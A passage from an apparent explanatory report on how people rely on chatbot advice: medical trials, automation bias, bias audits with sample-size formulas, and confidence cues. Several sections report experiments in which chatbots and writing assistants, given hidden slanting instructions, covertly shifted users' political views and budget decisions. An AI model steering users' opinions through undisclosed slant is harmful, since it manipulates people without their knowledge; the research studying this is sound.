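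An organization that controls its chatbot's setup could add a line like this once for everyone, instead of asking thousands of employees to remember a warning. It would still need someone to catch the remaining errors, because even with the caution, GPT-4o elaborated on nearly one in four invented details.

### Good advice that goes unused

In the largest experiment on members of the public, participants got much less help from chatbots than the chatbots could provide. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the underlying condition and decide what to do about it (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever sources they normally would.

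On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group.

At least 60 percentage points were therefore lost during the conversations. The researchers read 30 of the exchanges and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information in return (Nature Asia, 2026). A model tested alone gets the whole scenario as the researchers wrote it, but in a conversation it depends on the user to know which details are worth mentioning, such as a stiff neck with a headache.

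A user with a health question can go wrong in at least three ways: she may leave out the decisive symptom, believe a wrong answer, or disregard a correct one. An instruction to verify is aimed at the second failure. It could make the third more common, and it does not improve the description she types in.

The trial shows that a model's score on medical questions is a poor guide to how well people do with it. It doesn't show that warnings fail, because Bean and colleagues didn't test any. It also doesn't show that people trusted the chatbots too much, since they would have done far better if they had simply copied what the models answered when given the full scenario. The three models are old by now, and people might do somewhat better with a newer one that asked about the stiff neck.

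Doctors lose some of the benefit too. Wu and colleagues ran a randomized study in which 101 physicians wrote management plans for six cases each. For two cases they could not use AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use any tool. Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. But they often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them, and they scored lower than the leading models did alone. When they used the chat, they averaged 1.8 exchanges per case.

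If these physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, which rewarded completeness, and a busy doctor may leave out routine advice that she would give the patient anyway. Even so, a reminder to be skeptical could easily have made these plans worse by leading physicians to accept fewer of the recommendations.

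An earlier trial of 50 physicians found even less benefit. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The effect of access could plausibly be anything from a four-point loss to an eight-point gain. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial didn't test this.

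### Trained doctors and flawed advice

These studies used the models' ordinary answers, most of which were good. Researchers have also planted errors in answers to find out whether doctors catch them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Half the physicians could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

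Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given partly flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with partly flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Viewing the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

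The averages understate the effect of flawed advice because the second group received sound advice in three of its six cases. If it did as well on those three as the first group did, the whole loss came from the other three. The physicians' preferred diagnosis would then have been right in roughly 55% to 60% of the cases with flawed advice, compared with about 90% when the advice was sound. They still resisted or ignored the bad advice more often than not.

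Sánchez points out that every physician in the trial had taken the twenty-hour course, so nobody knows how untrained physicians would have done, and they might have done much worse. The trial therefore doesn't show that telling people to be critical is hopeless, even though the course provided far more training than any warning or staff email does.

The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the 14-point gap may be the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. Suppose, for illustration, that these physicians would have diagnosed 80% of cases correctly on their own. Sound advice would then have added about 10 points, and flawed advice would have taken away 20 to 25. In that case, ChatGPT would have helped overall, even with strong automation bias, as long as fewer than about three in ten of its recommendations were seriously flawed.

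*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a second trial with a similar design. The 72 AI-trained physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmark tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers derived the ratings and traffic lights from the judgments of three language models. This added information reduced the damage from the errors, and the group that saw it scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw the recommendations alone (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

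That is about half the loss that flawed advice caused in the first trial, though comparisons between separate trials are rough. The researchers tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the result can't be credited to either one alone. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, since it varied with the case and could show physicians which cases to check more closely. The benchmark figure was the same for every case, as a general warning would be.

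### What experience protects against

Years of practice might protect doctors from AI errors better than a course on AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment that predates most work on chatbots, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The suggestions used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for mammogram findings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

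| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the system's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The least experienced were also significantly more likely than the others to follow the system when it suggested too high a category.

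Sánchez cautions against applying these percentages to a clinic. The system was a simulation, the readings had no consequences for patients, and 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than a deployed system would produce. But the high error rate could bias the result in either direction. Frequent mistakes give a reader more chances to become suspicious, so a system that errs once in 200 cases might mislead people more often when it does err.

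Training in the subject may have a similar effect to experience. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more radiology training had less than a tenth of the odds of automation bias. The researchers want larger studies to confirm an effect this large. The residents worked from written descriptions rather than images, so their task may have been more like reading a chatbot's answer than reading an X-ray.

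This fits the experiments on warnings, in which people seemed to benefit only if they could judge the answer themselves. Sánchez suggests something similar for doctors. A radiologist can check a flagged spot on an image by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain why physicians might still accept a plausible wrong diagnosis after a course on AI, which teaches nothing about the disease in question.

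Explanations don't reliably help people catch an AI's errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that giving reasons for an AI's output can increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, who were much less accurate when given wrong AI advice than when working unaided. This comparison with unaided work, which the trial of 44 physicians lacked, suggests that bad advice is worse than no advice.

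An AI's omissions can also mislead people. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The study is small, and its test set was deliberately rich in errors, but it directly tests how people respond when an AI leaves something out. Omissions were also the most common severe errors that language models made in tests by Wu and colleagues. An instruction to check the AI's marks would not direct readers to the cancers it missed.

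Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians got the same wrong advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human expert, and it lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A warning about AI in particular may therefore address only part of the problem, because people who are uncertain tend to take advice from humans as well as from AI.

### The missing medical disclaimer

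Chatbots used to attach warnings to many health answers, but these had almost disappeared by 2025. It is hard to tell how much the warnings helped readers, because none of the 18 experiments that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate tested a medical disclaimer on patients or other members of the public.

The usual medical disclaimer also differs from "ChatGPT can make mistakes" because it typically adds an instruction to see a doctor. This could matter because a doctor who examines the patient can notice what the chatbot left out, including a symptom the patient didn't think to type. For a lay reader, seeing a doctor is about the only check that would catch an omission.

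Someone who books an appointment to check the answer to every question about a cold also wastes her own time and the doctor's. The disclaimer would be most useful if it appeared mainly when a symptom was dangerous or the description incomplete, and if it named the symptom or the missing detail. For example, "See a doctor today if your neck is stiff" gives a reader with a headache something she can act on, even if she didn't mention a stiff neck in her question.

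## Why bias is hard to notice in a single answer

A reader can find a false dose or an invented court case by checking the one answer that contains it. Jim O'Neill also told HHS staff to watch for bias, which is usually harder to check. A chatbot is biased if its answers systematically treat people or viewpoints differently in ways the facts don't justify. This difference recurs over many answers, any one of which may be defensible.

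Some bias is visible in a single answer, such as when a chatbot writes that an applicant will be less committed because she has children. An attentive employee can catch this, and O'Neill's email might help. But tests of language models mostly find subtler differences. A model may recommend different actions for people with identical cases (unequal recommendations), describe the same facts in a way that favors one side (slanted framing), or leave out facts about some people that it includes about others (omission).

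### Changing only the person

Researchers test for unequal recommendations by writing a case, changing only the person's stated group, and comparing the answers. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, gave ten models 100 invented cases of digestive complaints. Each case had a neutral version and 33 others that added details such as race, income, housing or gender identity. The models recommended a mental health assessment more often for several groups than for the neutral version. The odds were 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women (95% interval 1.23 to 1.84) and 1.63 times as high for Black patients without housing. If the models recommended an assessment in half of the neutral cases, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean they recommended one in 60% of the cases describing Black transgender women.

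A second study with a very similar design, *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (2026), found the opposite. Tessler, Omar and colleagues collected 2.04 million responses from 12 models, which recommended mental health referrals less often for Black transgender women (by 12.2 percentage points) and for patients experiencing homelessness (by 7.7 points). An earlier study of emergency cases, by some of the same researchers, matched the first result. Its nine models sent LGBTQIA+ patients to mental health assessment more often, and also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

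It isn't clear why the direction changed, as both the complaints and the models differed. A doctor who had learned from the earlier studies to watch for too many mental health referrals would have been watching for the wrong thing with a dizzy patient. She might help more by describing the patient thoroughly, since the gaps that Tessler and colleagues found shrank when the cases contained clearer diagnostic information.

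Hiring tests also differ on which group models favor, and some find no significant bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored the white names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favored the Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no significant gap. One of those four, GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, also showed no significant gap between men and women, while most of the other newer models favored women.

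A hiring office would have had trouble noticing even the most old-fashioned of these biases. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. Where the answers differed, 953 pairs favored the white name and 443 favored the Black one, so almost a third of the differences ran opposite to the overall bias.

Asking about pay instead of interviews produced a gap in favor of men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five models, most of them fairly old, estimate a salary. Estimates averaged 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the men's versions. Part of this gap came from wording, because the researchers had also described the men with words like "decisive" and the women with words like "empathetic". When the descriptions were the same, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in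 three of four models given the role of an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four given the role of a senior expert.

When GPT-4o-mini acted as a recruiter, its estimates for women were on average $899 lower than for men. Nobody could notice this difference from one woman's estimate alone, and for individual résumés it could favor either the man or the woman.

Telling a model to be fair does not reliably prevent bias. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the hiring prompts included realistic context. The models then favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 points in interview rates. A one-line caution like the one that made models repeat fewer invented medical details may therefore not work against bias.

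### True sentences that add up to a slant

Framing and omission are easiest to see when you compare two summaries of the same record. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took descriptions of 617 older people's needs from a London council's files and made a male and a female version of each. Two small models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, summarized both versions. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences on any measure, but Gemma's showed some, as in these pairs.

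| Gemma's summary of the male version | Gemma's summary of the female version |
|---|---|
| "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care" |
| "unable to access the community" | "able to manage her daily activities" |
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |

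Gemma used the word "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them for men. Its summaries contained 15,065 physical health terms for men and 14,391 for women, a difference of less than 5% that no one would notice by reading a few of them.

Rickman also checked whether the models had invented diagnoses for one sex, and found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million opportunities across all the models. The differences therefore came mainly from omission. A social worker who compared the third woman's summary with her file would find that she did have health complications, and might reasonably approve it. To notice bias, the social worker would have to ask whether the summary was specific enough, which depends partly on how specific it would have been about a man.

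Councils allocate care according to need, so vaguer summaries could lead to women receiving less care. Rickman didn't measure this, and a visit in person might correct a first impression. The contrast between two models from the same year is probably more useful than either result, since it means that a council can't infer much about the model it has bought from a general belief about "AI bias".

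### How many answers it takes

Suppose a clinic's chatbot recommends a specialist for 60% of patients in one group and 50% of equally ill patients in another. Out of 100 patients in the second group, 50 get no referral, compared with 40 if they were treated like the first group. Ten patients have lost a referral, but the chatbot can give a sensible reason in all 50 cases. Even a doctor who knew the size of the gap couldn't identify those ten by reading the answers more carefully, because the bias is in the group's overall referral rate rather than in particular answers.

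Comparing one patient from each group doesn't help much. Half of the time, the chatbot makes the same recommendation for both. In 30% of comparisons it refers only the patient from the first group, and in 20% only the patient from the second. Even after 20 patients from each group, the second group will have at least as many referrals as the first nearly a third of the time.

A standard formula gives the number of cases per group needed to detect such a gap:

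$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.24+0.25)}{0.10^2} \approx 384.$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two referral rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% level, at which the test would report a gap 5% of the time if there were none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning the test would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. Stricter versions of the formula give results as high as about 410, so 400 cases per group is a reasonable round number. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, and detecting a gap between 52% and 50% would take nearly 10,000 per group.

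A doctor who asked the chatbot about four patients from each group every week would need 100 weeks to reach 400 per group. She would have to record every recommendation, and the model would have to stay unchanged throughout. She would also have to be sure that the two groups were equally ill, which groups of real patients seldom are.

People notice discrimination better when they see the figures together. University of Michigan's *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them* describes experiments in which students judged an imaginary company that discriminated against women in all ten departments. Students who saw the pay data in one table were much more likely to spot this than students who saw one department at a time. A chatbot user is worse off than the second group, because she usually sees one person at a time and may never see the comparison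 group. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, add that people judging discrimination overlook information they could infer but haven't been given. What the chatbot would have written about someone else is information of that kind.

### Who could run the test

An organization can detect bias much faster than a doctor can if it copies the researchers' method. Someone collects a few hundred past cases, makes two versions of each that differ only in the person's group, runs them through the chatbot with the prompts that staff use, and counts the recommendations for each group. Using the same case twice removes the differences between patients, so the test needs fewer cases. If changing the group alters the recommendation in 20% of cases, 15% in one direction and 5% in the other, about 155 pairs are enough to detect the ten-point gap. Detecting a gap like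 the one in GPT-3.5-turbo's interview decisions would take about 1,000 pairs.

Testing many groups at once requires more cases. With 33 descriptions, as in the digestive and dizziness studies, testing at the 5% level would produce, on average, one or two false alarms per question even if the model were completely fair. The simplest correction for this raises the number of cases needed per group from 400 to about 800.

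A hospital's quality department, a personnel office with a data analyst, or whichever office manages the chatbot could run such a test. The company that makes the chatbot has the skills but doesn't know the forms and prompts that a particular office uses. Outside auditors could also run it. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, as Gao and colleagues mention. *BiasLab* (2026), which tested models on workplace questions, recommends that personnel departments evaluate a model before deploying it and not treat it as a neutral reference. Asking the chatbot itself is a poor substitute, because the models in that test uniformly favored using AI in hiring.

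### When people know about the slant

If a test finds bias, the organization could warn its staff about it. That would at least be more specific than telling them to watch for bias in general. The experiments on people who used slanted systems give only limited reason to expect such a warning to work.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from research on writing assistants that suggest the next words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set to argue for one side. The assistant shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterward.

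A follow-up with more than 2,500 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, tested whether warnings would prevent this. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those without one. This included people who accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. A disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's didn't prevent the shift.

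The researchers also tried warning people before they wrote and telling them afterward. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says they told people the AI would be, or had been, biased, and that "nothing helped". The magazine describes the warning slightly differently, saying participants were told they might encounter misinformation. Someone looking for misinformation could easily accept the experiment's suggestion that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment, because it is an argument rather than a fabricated fact. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that live suggestions changed people's views more than the same arguments in a static list, so some of the effect seems to come from seeing the words while writing a sentence.

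In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues studied awareness of bias without warning participants about it. They asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to act as a mayor and divide money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, then discuss the budget with GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 points and raised veterans' by 5.5.

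Afterward, 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot said it was biased, which is hardly better than guessing, even though the researchers had deliberately made the slant strong. The chatbot did not sway those who noticed the bias significantly more or less than those who didn't. This is only weak evidence that noticing bias doesn't help, because Fisher and colleagues couldn't randomly assign people to notice it, and they acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to find an effect. In a few comparisons, though, people who said they knew more about AI than most seemed slightly less susceptible.

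The conversations also show why fact-checking would not have helped much. All three versions of the chatbot used similar persuasion techniques but brought up different subjects. The conservative one talked more about safety and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one about equity and vulnerable residents. A participant could have confirmed every statement about veterans without learning what the chatbot had not mentioned about schools.

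These results differ from those of Orchinik and Rand, who found that a short warning cut persuasion by about half in political conversations with a chatbot. Perhaps people who know a chatbot may have a motive can resist it when it openly argues with them, but not when it finishes their sentences. The warnings also differed in wording, and no experiment has tested the same one in both settings. Warnings about bias sometimes work, but the failures make it risky to depend on one.

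Researchers have shown that biased advice can strongly influence hiring decisions, but they have not tested the effect of an explicit warning. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose three of five applicants for a series of jobs. Two applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Without AI advice, people favored white and non-white applicants about equally often. When a simulated AI recommended only the two white applicants for a high-status job, people chose a white majority 90% of the time. When it recommended only the non-white applicants, they chose a non-white majority about as often.

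The pattern was visible on the screen, but one round could not prove bias. An AI that picked two of four equally good applicants at random would choose both from the same group a third of the time. Participants also needed some way to break the tie, and following the advice did not lower the quality of the hire because the applicants were equally good. A recruiter who broke every tie this way could pass on all of the AI's bias without ever choosing a worse applicant.

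Even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were influenced by them. They were 44.6% less likely to favor white applicants for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white applicants. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations and is common in bias training. They chose applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test also draws attention to a person's own bias, not the AI's.

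### The same advice for different patients

In a randomized study, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found that chatbot advice improved physicians' decisions without adding bias (*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*). They showed 50 American physicians a video of a patient with possible heart trouble. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, and both actors used the same script. The physicians answered four questions. After each answer, they either read advice that GPT-4 had written in advance or consulted GPT-4 themselves, and then could change their answer.

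| Share of answers correct | Before GPT-4's advice | After GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who saw the white man | 47% | 65% |
| Physicians who saw the Black woman | 63% | 80% |

Both groups improved by about 18 points. The physicians did better with the Black woman from the start, the reverse of what an earlier study using the same videos found. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching.

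The physicians in the study got no biased advice, so the results don't show that physicians can resist it. The prepared advice was the same for both patients, and when the researchers repeated their prompts with and without the patient's race and gender, GPT-4's suggestions didn't change in substance. The physicians could still have introduced bias by trusting the advice more for one patient than for the other. There was no sign that they did, but with 25 physicians in each group and a single case, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

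The result is also specific to one version of GPT-4. When the researchers entered the same case again in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of a visit to the emergency department. A hospital that had tested the 2023 version for bias would have had to repeat the test.

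## Sources and signs of doubt inside the answer

Employees can use a cue that differs between answers to decide which ones to check, which a general warning doesn't let them do. The cue might be an "I'm not sure" at the start of a sentence, a figure in red, or a link to an unrelated page.

How useful a cue is depends on how much more often it appears with wrong answers than with right ones. Let *p* be the share of answers that are wrong, and suppose the cue appears with a share *h* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones. The share of marked answers that are wrong is then

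$$\frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}.$$

A general warning covers every answer, so *h* and *f* are both 1 and the formula gives *p*, the overall error rate. Now suppose that 5% of answers are wrong, and that a cue marks 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Out of 100 answers, it marks 12.5 on average. Three of those are wrong, so a marked answer has a 24% chance of being wrong. Of the 87.5 unmarked answers, two are wrong, a rate of 2.3%.

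In the earlier calculation, a four-minute check saved more time than it took when more than 4.4% of answers were wrong. By that standard, the employee should check the marked answers and leave the rest. Per 100 answers, this takes her 50 minutes and saves 270. Checking everything would take 400 minutes and save 450, so the cue raises the net gain from 50 minutes to 220. However, she misses the two errors in the unmarked answers.

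### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of stated doubt on 404 people. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could research them however they liked. Three groups also saw answers that the researchers got from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of those answers were wrong. For one of these groups, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". Another group saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but".

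| | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |

The phrase "I'm not sure" significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal phrases had smaller, non-significant effects in the same direction. The last two columns come from an exploratory analysis.

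The researchers had assigned the doubt at random, so it was as common with right answers as with wrong ones. By the formula above, participants couldn't tell from it which answers to reject. It probably helped because they could look up the answers themselves. In the "I'm not sure" group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others. Seeing doubt on some answers also seems to have made people more cautious about the rest. When the AI was wrong but expressed no doubt, this group got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw any doubt.

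With an AI that was wrong half the time, people who saw "I'm not sure" did about as well as people with no AI. If the same rates held for a system that was right 90% of the time, people would get 77% of questions right without it, 83% with its answers and 86% with expressions of doubt added to them.

The phrase also made people less willing to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25), so a company competing for users may be reluctant to add it.

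Small differences in wording may matter a good deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 92% with "I'm completely sure it's". A developer might well use "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" interchangeably.

Without phrases that express doubt, readers have trouble telling a model's strong answers from its weak ones. A model assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question, and researchers can use these to measure its confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this measure with how confident 301 people were in the model's answers after reading only the answer and explanation. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one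 wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers also wrote versions of the explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They kept only the judgments for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Here people were better at recognizing doubtful answers, but they did not choose the right option more often on multiple-choice questions. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to do better than the model. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

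Stated doubt improved decisions in Kim and colleagues' experiment with medical questions, but not in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. This may be because Kim and colleagues' participants could search for a better answer when they doubted one, whereas Steyvers and colleagues told people to use their own knowledge and the model's response.

### Marking the doubtful part

An answer may be right except for one figure, so marking that figure rather than the whole answer would save time. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three levels of detail for showing uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer's main claim, with a score for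 each, which the researchers call the relation level. A third saw individual words shaded a darker red the lower the probability the model had assigned them. The control group saw no uncertainty information. Everyone could open the links in the answer or search the web in a panel beside it.

The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it opened links for an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups and did not differ significantly.

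The diagram seems to have replaced outside sources. One participant who saw it said the tool had already summarized "all key information". It isn't clear that this did harm, since people who checked less were about as accurate. The skipped checks may not have helped much, because the questions were hard to answer even with a search engine. But the diagram didn't detectably save time. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the displays also differed in design and in how they estimated uncertainty.

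Highlighting worked much better in a shopping task. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 120 people use a search tool built on GPT-3 to choose between pairs of SUVs, looking for the one with more cargo space relative to its length. One group saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, a second group also saw the remaining measurements in green, and a third saw no colors. In the last comparison, where the tool's first response often contained a wrong measurement, 26% of people without colors chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red only and 58% of those who saw both colors. In the two easier comparisons, all three groups did about equally well.

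The colors led more people to ask follow-up questions. On the hard comparison, 31 people in the colored groups began by asking the tool to do the whole comparison, and 15 of them then asked another meaningful question. In the control group, 19 people began that way and at most two followed up.

The researchers designed the experiment so that asking again would correct the model's errors. They gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one in the hard comparison, so its errors tended to come with low confidence, and a second question got the right figures. An ordinary chatbot can be confident about a wrong measurement and repeat it. In the law-test experiment, where nobody had arranged the errors this way, coloring uncertain words seemed to make people reject good advice as well as bad.

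### What people take confidence to mean

A label such as "high confidence" is simpler than a diagram, but people disagree about what it means. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

In the survey, about 95% said they verify some answers but not all. They mostly looked online or reviewed the sources the chatbot had provided. Few asked the chatbot how confident it was, although 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot lacked confidence about a health question.

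Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong, including one that gave the drug's starting dose as 500 milligrams instead of 100. The researchers added a confidence label, a percentage, a speech bubble, source icons, or icons with a sentence about the sources, and left some answers unmarked. One of the low-confidence sentences included the instruction to "double-check with your favourite gardening resource", which appears only when there is some doubt.

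People rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence indicator at 3.77 out of 5 and those with a low-confidence indicator at 3.62. No indicator format made a detectably bigger difference than the others. Ratings differed about as little between right answers (3.78) and wrong ones (3.63), so participants could hardly tell them apart.

After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust in the chatbot or their impression of it. This is a weak argument against indicators, because someone who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs a label showing how likely it is to be wrong. Office workers usually have to decide before finding out, so the small effect on first impressions is more relevant. But Warren and colleagues measured opinions of a screenshot rather than reliance, and the participants had no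 decision to make.

The interviews suggest that the effect was weak partly because people interpreted the percentages differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and some as how closely the answer matched its source. One person thought that high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

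### Explanations and links

Interviewees also wanted sources they could judge for themselves. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sources help. The researchers gave 308 people eight two-option questions, chosen because fewer than half of people got them right without help. Participants also saw answers from an invented chatbot called Theta, half of them wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither.

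The last column in this table applies the same rates to a chatbot that is wrong only one time in ten.

| The answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct, half of answers wrong | Correct, one in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

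Explanations and links both made people accept more right answers. Explanations also made them accept more wrong answers, while links made them accept fewer, so links helped however accurate the chatbot was. By the break-even rule, explanations would do more harm than good only if more than about 70% of answers were wrong. The last column isn't a forecast, because participants found the wrong answers to these questions more plausible than the right ones, which is unlikely to be true of most questions at work.

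Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of those for right answers did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, a share of about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer in 69.7% of cases when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, so the questions may account for some of the difference.

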